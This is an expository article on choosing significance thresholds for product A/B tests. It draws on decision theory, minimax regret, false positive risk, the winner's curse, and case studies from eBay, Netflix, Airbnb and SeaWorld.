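Both formulas contain a term that reflects the prior. It grows with the square of the noise because the prior matters more when the data are noisy. The two-outcome formula also has a fixed term, δ/2, because an observed effect much smaller than δ is evidence that the true effect is zero.

If *k* is 1, the prior term vanishes, and the shop launches when the observed effect is more than half of δ. In a precise test, that cutoff is many standard errors from zero, so its p-value is tiny, while in a noisy test it is less than one standard error from zero. The best one-sided level is 0.003 when *d* is 5.6, 0.08 when *d* is 2.8, and 0.24 when *d* is 1.4.

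In the other model, a small gain measured in a precise test is probably real, and small gains are worth having, so the measured gain doesn't need to reach half of some target. A noisy test needs a larger measured gain to outweigh the prior knowledge that most ideas fail. The required gain grows faster than the standard error, so the significance level gets stricter as noise increases.

When *k* is above 1 and a test is so noisy that its data contain almost no information, both models imply that the team should not launch, because it expects to lose by launching. In the two-outcome model with a *k* of 4.8, the best one-sided level loosens from 0.025 to 0.038 as *d* falls from 2.8 to 1.8, but it is down to 0.019 at a *d* of 1.

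The model with effects of all sizes usually describes product tests better, since a new button may help a little, do almost nothing or hurt a little. The two-outcome model fits better when an idea can fail completely, like a drug that doesn't reach its target in the body. A team with little traffic therefore can't justify a loose threshold just by saying that its tests are noisy. If most of its ideas fail and their effects vary in size, noise is a reason for a stricter threshold.

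### Minimax regret

A new team with no past tests from which to estimate a prior, or anyone who distrusts priors, can instead judge a rule by its worst case. The traditional minimax criterion selects the rule whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. But Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, point out that when the choice is whether to adopt something new, this criterion always selects the rule of never adopting anything, because any new option could turn out to be terrible.

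In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging decisions by their regret, the loss compared with the best decision had the truth been known. Rejecting a change that would have earned £1 million then counts as heavily as launching one that loses £1 million. The minimax regret rule is the one whose largest average regret, over all possible true effects, is smallest.

For a given true effect, average regret is the size of the effect multiplied by the probability of the wrong decision. Suppose a shop launches whichever version looks better. If the true effect is tiny, the shop will be wrong almost half the time but lose little, and if the effect is huge, it will almost never be wrong. The worst case is an effect of 0.75 standard errors in either direction, which the shop will get wrong 23% of the time, for an average regret of 0.17 standard errors. A cutoff above zero would reduce the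 regret from harmful changes but increase it for good ones, and a cutoff below zero would do the opposite. The maximum regret is therefore smallest at a cutoff of zero, which is again a one-sided threshold of 0.5.

The economist Charles Manski introduced this way of choosing treatments in 2004 (Opocher 2026, *Producing Policy Recommendations*). Jörg Stoye worked out the exact rule for small samples in 2009. For a trial with two equal groups and success-or-failure outcomes, the rule is to choose the treatment with more successes and toss a coin if they tie.

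*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes how Manski and Aleksey Tetenov, another economist, compared two ways of choosing a treatment after a trial with 145 patients per group. If doctors choose whichever treatment did better, the maximum regret is 0.01, or one lost success per hundred patients. If they adopt the new treatment only when it passes a one-sided test at 0.05, the maximum regret is 0.05. The test does worst when the new treatment raises the success rate by about eight percentage points, an improvement it would miss about 60% of the time.

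### How heavily a 0.05 test weights false adoption

The rule so far treats a harmful adoption and a missed improvement of the same size as equally bad. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov (2012) multiplies the regret from adopting something worse (type I regret) by a weight *K*, but leaves the regret from rejecting something better (type II regret) unweighted. The best cutoff makes the largest weighted type I regret equal to the largest type II regret.

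A one-sided test at 0.05 has a cutoff of 1.645. Its largest type I regret is about 0.0082 standard errors, because a change harmful enough to matter hardly ever passes. Its largest type II regret is about 0.84 standard errors, which is 102 times as large, so the test is best only for someone who thinks a loss matters 102 times as much as an equal gain.

Tetenov (2014) contrasts this result with a simpler calculation in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. If every false adoption carries a loss of *K* and every missed improvement a loss of 1, whatever the size of the effect, the minimax level is 1/(*K* + 1), and a test at 0.05 corresponds to a weight of 19. The weight rises to 102 if smaller harms count for less. Tetenov calculated the weights of 102 and 970 in the last column below, and the same method gives the others.

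| One-sided level | Two-sided level | Weight on false adoption if all errors of a kind cost the same | Weight if costs grow with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 99 | 970 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 39 | 280 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 19 | 102 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 9 | 34 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 4 | 10 |

By this standard p = 0.2 is still very cautious, since using it means weighting losses 34 times as heavily as gains. Someone who weights losses three times as heavily as gains, already a strong aversion to loss, should use a one-sided level of 0.34. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) also finds the minimax-regret rule less conservative than tests at 0.01 or 0.05, in settings where even unlimited data would leave the effect uncertain.

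But minimax regret still involves an implicit assumption about the prior. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that their minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for someone who holds a "least favourable" prior, and such priors include ones that are symmetric around zero. A team that uses the criterion therefore behaves as if its ideas were as likely to help as to hurt, which can be expensive if it knows the odds are different. Suppose 20% of its ideas help and *s* equals *t*. If the team launches whatever looks better, it will earn only 10% of what the best threshold would earn, and if *s* is twice *t* it will lose money. A two-sided threshold of 0.05 would do better in both cases.

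Planning for the worst case can also lead to absurd rules. Stoye considered a trial in which the effect might depend on a continuous trait, such as a patient's exact weight. No finite trial includes a patient of exactly the same weight as the next patient to be treated. Unless the doctor assumes that similar patients respond similarly, the minimax-regret rule is to ignore the trial and toss a coin. Stoye found that the best rule can pool the patients again if there is a limit on how much the trait can matter. The criterion therefore also needs sensible assumptions about what is possible, though not about what is likely.

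A threshold of 0.5 also depends on the choice being final. If the experimenter can pay for another test, Epanomeritakis and Viviano's rule has a middle range of results that call for more testing before adopting or rejecting the change. This range is wider when the follow-up test costs less. So a strict threshold can be sensible if results that miss it lead to more testing, but not if they lead to rejection, as they do in many product teams.

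### Rough costs

The best significance level varies widely with the success rate and the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. *Error costs when testing at multiple alpha levels* (2024) argues that researchers can't define those costs well enough to find the best level, and recommends testing at several levels at once and reporting all the results. This suits a published finding, but a shop still has to decide whether to launch a change.

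Sudijono and colleagues explain why product teams struggle to estimate costs. Each new feature makes the software more complicated, nobody records exactly how much time people spend on a joint project, and the test metric is rarely money. They estimated that a one-sided threshold of 0.05 would be best at Netflix if launching cost about nine times the average effect, a cost they thought realistic for some ideas but not for others.

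Rough figures may be enough, however, because costs enter the two-outcome formula through a logarithm. At a *d* of 2.8, doubling the cost ratio raises the cutoff by only 0.25. If a team calculates a best two-sided level of 0.20, but its cost ratio could be off by a factor of two either way, the best level is between 0.13 and 0.30, so 0.05 is too strict.

### Uncertain priors

Errors in the estimated success rate matter more when tests are noisy. If the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the best one-sided threshold lies between 0.26 and 0.40 when *s* is half of *t*, and between 0.005 and 0.15 when *s* is twice *t*. Teams with noisier tests therefore need a more accurate prior, but their own past results give a worse estimate of it.

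Past tests are a guide only if the new idea resembles the old ones. Epanomeritakis and Viviano caution that even similar programmes in different places may not meet this condition, since the ones chosen for future use may differ from those already studied. Sudijono and colleagues note that old product tests become less relevant as a team uses up its easy improvements. They recommend a minimax rule or a conventional test for an idea that doesn't plausibly belong with the rest.

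The shape of the prior also matters. Goldberg and Johndrow found that eBay's past results had many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and their fitted prior implied a best one-sided threshold of 0.45 for a typical test. With such a prior, the cutoff rises as the average idea gets worse, but only until the average effect is about one standard error below zero. It then falls back towards zero. A result far above the average could come from sampling noise or a rare excellent idea, and the team should believe it when excellent ideas are more common than noise that extreme.

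The prior must also include earlier tests of the same idea. Teams often adjust a failed feature and try again, and a team that keeps retesting at 0.20 will eventually launch almost anything. Goldberg and Johndrow worked out that if the adjustments make no real difference and the tests are equally noisy, the cutoff for the new test is the original cutoff minus the sum of the earlier *z* values. Suppose that 20% of ideas help, *s* equals *t*, and the first test gave a *z* of −1. The second *z* must then exceed 1.84 instead of 0.84, which lowers the one-sided level from 0.20 to 0.033.

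A looser threshold may also change which ideas people propose. Tetenov's 2014 paper considers companies that know their product is useless but would profit from its approval. They will pay for a trial if the chance of passing is high enough, so loosening the threshold may lower the share of tested products that work. Designers inside a company have less to gain from a useless feature, though a designer whose bonus depends on launches might also test more of them under a looser threshold.

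### Is a gain worth as much as an equal loss?

The model with effects of all sizes assumes that a lift of 2% is worth twice as much as a lift of 1%, and that a loss of 1% cancels a gain of 1%. This is nearly true for a company that runs hundreds of small tests, because the results add up and no single one matters much. Ordinary caution wouldn't lower the threshold to 0.05. Sudijono and colleagues calculated that Netflix would have to weigh losses about 60 times as heavily as gains for a one-sided threshold of 0.05 to be the best choice. Tetenov's lecture slides on the same problem, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), report that the usual ways of valuing large and small gains unequally can't easily justify such a test.

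Someone may also care about how much regret varies between samples. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes minimising the average of squared regret, which penalises large mistakes more. The best rule then gives the new option to only a fraction of people unless the evidence is overwhelming. The minimax fraction is one half at a *z* of zero and 98% at the green button's *z* of 1.555. A website could easily show green to 98% of its visitors, but Opocher finds it hard to imagine a government assigning a policy to its whole population at random. The rule still treats the old and new options alike, so it doesn't favour a strict threshold.

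The assumption that losses and gains deserve equal weight is weakest in medicine. Many doctors consider it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died, even though the number of deaths is the same. This is a reason to weight losses more heavily, and the mathematics allows it. But under minimax regret, a weight of three only lowers the one-sided level to 0.34. Justifying a one-sided level of 0.025 on this ground alone requires a weight of about 280, which means letting nearly 280 patients die to avoid killing one.

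## How many successful product tests are false positives

The best threshold for a product team depends on how often its ideas work, and the companies that test the most report that most of theirs don't. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected several of the published figures. The share of ideas that improved the company's main measure of success was about 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads, and 8% in Airbnb's search team. Avinash Kaushik, who writes about web analytics, put it at 20%.

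Bernhardsson was more optimistic, partly because few past A/B tests had shown negative results. But a change that does nothing usually gives an inconclusive result, so a shortage of clear failures doesn't mean most ideas work. Choosing ideas carefully doesn't guarantee success either. Kohavi (2024), in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, points out that teams had rated nearly all of the tested ideas highly enough to build them.

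### Estimating a success rate

A company can't observe its success rate directly. It sees only its win rate, the share of tests that show a significant improvement. Some wins are false, and some real improvements don't win. If failed ideas have no effect, the two rates are related by

win rate = (success rate × power) + (1 − success rate) × alpha/2

The calculation halves alpha because only improvements count as wins. With a 10% success rate, 80% power and an alpha of 0.05, the win rate is 10.25%, close to the success rate because the false wins roughly offset the improvements that the tests miss. At an alpha of 0.20 and the same power, the win rate is 17%. A team can therefore raise its win rate by loosening its threshold, even if its ideas are no better.

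In comments on the 2022 paper, Kohavi suggested two ways to estimate the true rate. A company that knows the typical power of its tests can solve an equation like the one above. It can also repeat the tests whose results were close to the threshold and see how many replicate.

Published success rates are rough, because companies count in different ways. Airbnb's rate is at least consistent with other results from the same team. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search raised conversion by a total of 6%, and that the average successful experiment raised it by 0.3%. That implies about 20 successes, or 8%.

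Kohavi and Chen (2024), in *False Positives in A/B Tests*, warn that people often confuse ideas with experiments. A team can test several versions of one idea, so the success rate for ideas can be higher than the rate for experiments. Kevic, Murphy and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Experimentation in Continuous Deployment*, studied 21,220 experiments at Bing and found that the experimentation process took 42 days on average, including repeated runs of a week or two. Bing eventually shipped the code from 33.4% of the experiments, more than twice its reported success rate. To calculate how many successes are false positives, a team needs the success rate per experiment, because each run is another chance to get a false positive.

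Success rates also depend on how good the existing product is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a company that tests new versions against an already optimised default, where most are expected to have no effect. A new shop with an awkward checkout page may have a higher success rate than Airbnb, but it has few past tests to check this against.

### From success rate to false positive risk

Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. At 80% power, 80 of those 100 pass. At a two-sided threshold of 0.05, 2.5% of the 900 useless ideas, or about 22, also pass. The team has about 102 winners, and 22% of them do nothing. That share, the false positive risk, rises to 53% at a threshold of 0.20 and the same power, because 90 useless ideas pass along with the 80 good ones.

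This is Bayes' rule, which in general gives

false positive risk = (1 − success rate) × alpha/2 ÷ win rate

If the team moves to a threshold of 0.20 and keeps its original sample size, power rises to 94% and the false positive risk is 49%. The table applies the formula to each published success rate. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculated the figures for 0.05, and the rest use the same method.

| Source | Success rate | Risk at 0.05, 80% power | Risk at 0.20, 80% power | Risk at 0.20, same users as at 0.05 |
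|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 20% | 18% |
| Kaushik | 20% | 11% | 33% | 30% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 41% | 38% |
| Booking.com, Netflix, Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 53% | 49% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 59% | 55% |

With a significance threshold of 0.20 and 80% power, four in five launches would be real improvements at Microsoft's success rate, but fewer than half would be at Airbnb's.

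For a given success rate, the false positive risk depends only on the ratio of alpha to power. Raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.20 at 80% power therefore increases the risk as much as keeping alpha at 0.05 and letting power fall to 20%. A team that runs tiny tests at 0.05 can easily end up with a larger share of false positives among its successful tests than a team that runs properly sized tests at 0.20.

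The website GuessTheTest publicised an extreme case, in which 3 of 82 visitors converted on a company's old landing page and 12 of 75 converted on the new one. The reported lift was 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculated that a test of this size had about 3% power to detect a lift of 10%. With that power and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive risk is 63%, even if a third of ideas work.

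### An estimate from Optimizely's customers

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) uses test results, rather than companies' reported success rates, to estimate the share of false positives. It analyses 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments on a commercial platform. MarketerHire's *A/B testing tips from Wharton* identifies the platform as Optimizely and dates the data to 2014.

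Analysts can estimate how many changes did nothing without knowing which ones. If a change has no effect, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while real effects tend to produce small p-values. So if 350 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5, and hardly any of those come from real effects, about 700 of the changes did nothing, since about half of their p-values should be above 0.5.

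Berman and Van den Bulte used three methods and found that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. At a two-sided threshold of 0.05, 18% to 25% of significant results were false positives, and at 0.10, 28% to 37% were. They attributed these rates mostly to the number of changes that had no effect, not to low power. They counted significant losses as well as gains, but their range at 0.05 includes the 22% that Bayes' rule gives for a team with a 10% success rate.

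They did not report a figure for 0.20. If the real effects were all about the same size, their estimates would imply that about 40% of significant results at that level are false.

### The case for stricter levels

Kohavi and Chen argue that false positives are expensive in many kinds of software, and that an alpha of 0.05 already allows too many of them when only 10% to 20% of experiments succeed. Part of the expense is maintaining useless features, so Kohavi advises against shipping most changes whose results are flat (not significant in either direction). He also thinks it is worth moving more slowly to be sure of going in the right direction.

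A false positive can also lead a team to stop looking for something better. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimated that experimenters who stop because of a false discovery forgo 1.95% in lift, which is more than about three quarters of the lifts observed in the study. But this assumes they stop. A team with a long list of ideas will go on to the next one and lose much less.

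Airbnb's search team responded by lowering alpha to 0.01. For a team with a 10% success rate and 80% power, this cuts the false positive risk from 22% to 5% but requires 49% more users per test. The search relevance team at Bing instead repeated every test that gave a significant improvement. Kohavi squares 22% to get a 4.8% chance that two wins in a row are both false. Bayes' rule gives about 0.9%, because an idea that has already won once is more likely to be good. But only 64% of real improvements will pass two tests that each have 80% power.

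Repeating only the doubtful results takes less traffic. At Airbnb, the team reran tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. A change with no effect lands in that range only 9% of the time, so most tests need no extra traffic. Kohavi and Chen propose a more formal version that extends only selected experiments. It is based on group sequential testing, in which analysts examine the data at planned times and adjust the thresholds to account for the repeated looks. They report that their procedure reduces false positives and increases power, with a small increase in running time.

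Replication also makes a threshold of 0.20 easier to defend. Suppose the shop tests each idea on 69,000 visitors per group, repeats the test if the idea wins at 0.20, and launches only after a second win. If 10% of its ideas work, 17% of all the ideas it tests will need the second test, so the average idea will use about 81,000 visitors per group, compared with 119,000 for a single test at 0.05. The false positive risk will be 12% instead of 22%. The shop is less likely to launch each idea that works, but it can test more ideas with the same traffic and will find about 18% more real improvements. This requires a steady supply of ideas that are cheap to build.

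### The winner's curse

Even when a winning change helps, it usually helps less than the test suggested. A result is more likely to pass the significance threshold if luck has made it look larger, so the average winner's measured effect is an overestimate. This is called the winner's curse, and it is worst in small tests, where only a very large measured effect can pass. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, shows that a company's estimate of what its launches achieved becomes less biased as statistical power increases.

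In 2023 the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a paper by Biswas, Abell and Chacko that reported a large benefit from rounding the corners of buttons. In their A/B test, visitors clicked in 7.19% of 445 visits with square corners and 11.18% of 474 visits with round ones. The lift was 55% (p = 0.037), with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 147%. With only 919 visits, the lift had to be above about 52% to be significant.

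Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues doubted the result because such changes rarely move a metric by more than 2% or 3%. While their first two replications were running, they asked people with experience of more than ten A/B tests to predict the effect. The median of the 87 predictions was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%. The researchers calculated that if rounding raised clicks by 2%, the original test had only a 3% chance of detecting the increase, and a significant result would exaggerate it by a factor of about 28.

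They ran tests at SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian shopping sites, Obs and Obs-BYGG. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns* (Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer, 2026) describes a fourth replication, in which the wholesaler METRO tested the change in Russia.

| Test | Size | Lift from round corners | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
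| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 2.0 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |
| METRO Russia | 7.4 million users | −0.07% | 0.83 |

The first three replications combined give a lift of 0.21% (p = 0.08). Adding METRO's result with the same kind of weighting lowers the estimate to about 0.18% and raises the p-value to about 0.11. Rounding may therefore help slightly, but the original estimate was about 300 times too large.

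*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of four popular design ideas, including faster pages and a call-to-action button that stays on screen. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were significant at 0.05 in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

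Very large gains do occur. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a new way of displaying ad headlines at Bing, which managers had left untested for more than six months. When an engineer tried it, revenue rose so fast that it set off an alert for suspicious results, but the 12% gain was real. However, Kohavi says that when his colleagues at Microsoft investigated improvements of more than 5%, they found a mistake 90% of the time.

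A company can allow for the winner's curse by reducing its measured gains. Bing deducted 20%, which matched its later results well. The simple model in which ideas either work or do nothing gives almost the same deduction, 21%, with Bing's 15% success rate, 80% power and an alpha of 0.05.

For a team with a 10% success rate, the deduction from measured gains is 26% at a threshold of 0.05. At 0.20, it rises to 39% if the team keeps the same number of users, and to 52% if it uses the looser threshold to run smaller tests. Most of the increase comes from useless changes, whose measured gains are entirely due to luck. A team that switches to 0.20 without changing its deduction will promise its managers more growth than it can deliver.

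### Should SeaWorld round its buttons?

SeaWorld's p-value was 0.20, right at the proposed threshold. Round buttons raised the share of users who clicked any button from 47.13% to 47.21%, a relative lift of 0.16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08% to +0.40%.

The researchers had committed in advance to the standard calculation, which gave a p-value of 0.20. The test software, Optimizely, gave 0.08 for the same data because it uses a different method that allows for repeated checks of the results. Optimizely's default alpha is 0.10, so a company that relied on its result would have declared round buttons the winner.

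The standard error of SeaWorld's lift was about 0.125%. Suppose the true effects of similar changes have the same standard deviation. This is plausible for a mature site, since Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues note that effects at Bing rarely exceed 0.3%. The expected lift is then 0.08% if half of such changes help, 0.03% if one in five helps, and zero if one in ten helps. One in ten is the typical success rate for a large company, and at that rate launching SeaWorld's change and not launching it are equally good.

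SeaWorld can therefore round its buttons if its designers prefer them that way. It has already paid for the development and testing, and rounded corners need almost no maintenance, so Kohavi's main reason for rejecting changes with flat results hardly applies. Further testing would be a poor use of traffic, because the site would need about 8 million users, or almost 17 weeks at the original test's rate, for an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 0.21% at an alpha of 0.05.

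But SeaWorld shouldn't expect to sell more tickets. The experiment counted clicks on any button, including those that chose a date, and even a site this large didn't have enough users to measure an effect on purchases or revenue. The case for round buttons is weaker at a company that still has to design and test them. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues doubt that such a small effect deserves priority over other ideas, which would need the same developers.

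### Why a high false positive risk can still be profitable

A team can make its false positive risk as low as it likes by using a stricter threshold. If 10% of its ideas work and its tests have 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, lowering the threshold to 0.0001 with the same sample size would reduce the risk to 0.3%, but the team would miss 86% of its real improvements. The false positive risk is the share of launches that have no real benefit, so it doesn't account for missed improvements or the cost of useless launches.

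The rule that produces the largest gain can therefore lead to many mistakes. In the earlier model with effects of all sizes, where 20% of ideas help and the noise equals the spread of true effects, the best one-sided threshold was 0.20. A third of the changes that pass this threshold are harmful. The team still gains by launching every change that passes, because it can't tell which ones are harmful and those do little damage.

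A team deciding whether to loosen its threshold should look at the additional launches rather than the average launch. Among 1,000 ideas with a 10% success rate, moving from 0.05 to 0.20 with the same number of users per test adds about 14 real improvements and 67 useless changes. So five out of six of the additional launches do nothing, compared with 49% of all launches at 0.20. With a one-third success rate, the move adds about 45 improvements and 50 useless changes.

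At the 10% success rate, the looser level pays off if a real improvement is worth more than about six times the cost of launching and maintaining a change. Kohavi's figures show how much this depends on the size of the business. Bing's annual revenue was $6.2 billion, so a 0.2% lift was worth about $12 million a year. For lifts of that size, the looser level would pay off if each change cost less than about $2 million a year. For a startup with revenue of $5 million, the same lift is worth $10,000, and the cost limit is about $1,700, which a few days of an engineer's time could use up. A startup has too few users to detect a 0.2% lift anyway. If it tests bolder ideas that could raise revenue by 5%, each success is worth $250,000 a year, and the limit rises to about $42,000.

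## Which threshold earns most across many product tests

Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, of which ten are good and worth one unit of profit each, and the other 90 do nothing. With 80% power at a two-sided level of 0.05, it will adopt 8 good ideas and about 2 useless ones. With the same sample sizes and a level of 0.20, it will adopt about 9.4 good ideas and 9 useless ones.

At this success rate, the company gains 1.36 more units from 8.1 more adoptions with the looser level. As before, the looser level therefore pays off only if an adoption costs less than about 17%, or one-sixth, of a good idea's value. The table shows the profit in units for a range of adoption costs.

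| Cost of one adoption (share of a good idea's value) | Profit at 0.05 | Profit at 0.20 | Best two-sided level | Profit at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 9.4 | Adopt everything | 10.0 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 8.4 | 0.26 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 7.5 |
| 17% | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.06 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

Setting the threshold too high can lose a company much more profit than setting it too low. A company that uses 0.05 when adoption is free earns 15% less than it would at 0.20, while one that uses 0.20 when adoption costs half of a good idea's value earns 94% less than it would at 0.05. A company that knows only that adoption costs between 5% and 30% of a good idea's value could use 0.10 and come within 5% of the best possible profit.

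### When some ideas do harm

Now suppose 30 of the 90 empty ideas are harmful, and each would lose a quarter of a unit. Even if adoption is free, adopting everything would earn only 2.5 units. Testing at 0.05 earns 8.0 units, testing at 0.20 earns 9.2, and testing at the best two-sided level, 0.33, earns 9.3.

The harmful ideas make little difference to the choice between 0.05 and 0.20. On average, fewer than one of the 30 will pass at 0.20, because a harmful idea needs more luck to look good than an idea with no effect. The company therefore pays for fewer useless adoptions, and the break-even cost rises slightly, from 17% to 19%.

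This protection covers only harm that the test measures. Suppose the 30 ideas leave the test metric unchanged but annoy users, so that each one launched later loses a quarter of a unit. Three of them will pass at 0.20 and lose 0.75 units in total. At 0.05 the loss is 0.19 units, so the looser threshold's lead shrinks from 1.36 units to 0.8. Sudijono and colleagues warn that optimising short-term metrics can hurt users and provoke a backlash, so a company needs a good metric before it can safely loosen the threshold.

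### eBay

Real product changes have effects of many sizes. Goldberg and Johndrow used the tests eBay ran in 2016 to estimate the distribution of these effects, measured as percentage changes in revenue per user. The average change lowered revenue per user by 0.02%. A typical test had a standard error of 0.30%, which is larger than most of the effects.

They then calculated the average gain for every possible cutoff. The best rule was to launch any feature with a measured lift above 0.04%, which corresponds to the one-sided threshold of 0.45. This means eBay should launch almost any feature that tests better than the old version.

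That calculation includes the change in revenue but not the cost of launching. The table adds this cost to Goldberg and Johndrow's model and expresses it as the revenue lift needed to pay for the launch.

| Launch cost, as a revenue lift | Smallest measured lift worth launching | Best one-sided threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.45 |
| 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.37 |
| 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.24 |
| 0.13% | 0.38% | 0.10 |
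| 0.18% | 0.49% | 0.05 |
| 0.24% | 0.59% | 0.025 |

A two-sided level of 0.20 (one-sided 0.10) is best when a launch costs as much as a 0.13% lift in revenue would earn. A typical effect at eBay, positive or negative, is close to that size. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, such a lift is worth $1.3 million a year. Few changes cost that much, so a company of this size could often justify a threshold looser than 0.20. The table doesn't apply to a small company, because its tests are noisier and a feature costs it a larger share of revenue.

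Goldberg and Johndrow also suggested that repeated testing of modified features might partly explain why the 0.05 threshold has survived. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for repeated testing, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.45 by nine gives 0.05, and 99% of the features tested at eBay in 2016 had nine tests or fewer.

This justifies 0.05 only for the most heavily tested features. The same correction would give a threshold of at least 0.075 for the 95% of features that had six tests or fewer, and 0.45 for a feature with a single test. Goldberg and Johndrow themselves called the argument unsatisfactory.

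### Netflix

Sudijono and colleagues did a similar analysis at Netflix. They fitted normal distributions to the effects in three groups of related experiments, and all three were centred near zero. For a test with 5 million users in one of these groups, the best one-sided threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05.

They also simulated the returns from many tests and found that the conventional rule could lose nearly 80% of those returns. The rule in the simulation required a result 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is a two-sided level of 0.05. The 80% is the worst case over many combinations of users and ideas, so it isn't an estimate of what Netflix was losing.

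A simple calculation shows how the loss can be so large. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true effects and *s* the standard error of a test, as before. If the average idea has no effect and adoption is free, a rule that requires a result *c* standard errors above zero earns this share of what the company would gain by launching whatever is ahead:

e^(−*c*²*s*² / 2(*s*² + *t*²))

| Noise of the test | Earned at two-sided 0.05 | Earned at two-sided 0.20 |
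|---|---|---|
| *s* is half of *t* | 68% | 85% |
| *s* equals *t* | 38% | 66% |
| *s* is twice *t* | 22% | 52% |

A loss of nearly 80% is about what to expect when the noise is twice the spread of the true effects, because even a valuable change then rarely reaches 1.96 standard errors. But in the noisiest case of the earlier calculation, for a team whose ideas mostly fail, 0.05 earned much more than 0.20. So the large loss at Netflix depends on the average idea there being nearly harmless.

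Three assumptions could make a one-sided 0.05 the best choice at Netflix. The first is an adoption cost about nine times the average idea's loss. Sudijono and colleagues put that cost at roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. The second is a weight of about 60 on losses. The third is a prior in which hardly any ideas help, which is far more pessimistic than Netflix's own.

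They changed these assumptions one at a time, but a company may have both poor ideas and high costs. When *s* equals *t* and half of the ideas help, a one-sided threshold of 0.05 is best if a launch costs 0.82*t*. That cost falls to 0.40*t* if 20% of ideas help, and to 0.18*t* if 10% help. So a moderate launch cost is enough to justify the conventional threshold for a company with a poor record. Sudijono and colleagues accept that some combination of factors could justify it, but in their experience many firms have never measured their costs and just follow tradition.

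They also considered the objection that false positives mislead the people who design the next features. They propose launching whatever has a positive expected return, but investing in follow-up ideas only when the evidence meets a higher standard. This applies Tukey's distinction between decisions and conclusions to product development. They found little research on how much false positives harm later innovation, so nobody can yet estimate that harm reliably.

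### When a cost of 2% changes the answer

The eBay and Netflix results favour launching almost any variant that is ahead, at least when launches are free. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) tests how well that policy performs when launching has a small cost. Schultzberg and Frånberg work on Spotify's experimentation platform.

The simulation covered 5,000 tests with up to 1,000 users in each group. In 70% of the tests, the change had no effect. In the rest, the effects followed a normal distribution centered on zero, with an average size of 0.16 standard deviations of the metric. When a rule made the wrong choice, its loss equaled the size of the effect. Every launch also had a fixed cost.

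The most permissive rule was to stop a test once the expected loss from choosing the leading version was small enough, and then choose that version. This led to launching about half of the changes. A stricter rule was to launch a change only if it was ahead and the Bayes factor was above 2. The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a range of possible effects with how well they fit no effect. About 18% of tests met both conditions.

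The permissive rule did best when launches were free, but the stricter rule did better once each launch cost 0.003 standard deviations, or about 2% of the average size of a real effect. At higher costs, two even stricter rules did best, one of them a sequential test at 0.05.

This 2% differs from the 17% in the example of the 100 ideas because the two figures compare different rules. Both are break-even costs, found by dividing the additional gain by the additional launches. The 17% is for loosening a two-sided level from 0.05 to 0.20. The 2% is for Schultzberg and Frånberg's permissive rule, which is much looser and launches whatever is ahead, like a one-sided threshold of 0.5.

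If the company with 100 ideas also went from a threshold of 0.20 to launching every idea that was ahead in its test, it would launch about 0.6 more good ideas and 36 more empty ones. The break-even cost of that step is 1.7%. The next table gives the break-even cost of both steps, in the example and in Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulated population. The figures for the simulated population assume tests with exactly 1,000 users per group and no early stopping.

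| Change of rule | Break-even cost with 100 ideas | Break-even cost in the simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| From two-sided 0.05 to two-sided 0.20 | 17% of a good idea's value | 10% of the average real effect |
| From two-sided 0.20 to launching whatever is ahead | 1.7% of a good idea's value | 1.8% of the average real effect |

The first step has a lower break-even cost in the simulated population because real effects there vary in size. The improvements that pass at 0.20 but fail at 0.05 are mostly small, so detecting them is worth less.

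In that population, a fixed test with a two-sided threshold of 0.20 would launch about 19% of the changes, almost the same share as the Bayes factor rule that took the lead at 2%. The simulation is therefore a strong argument against launching whichever version is ahead, but it gives some support to a threshold of 0.20 when launches cost little.

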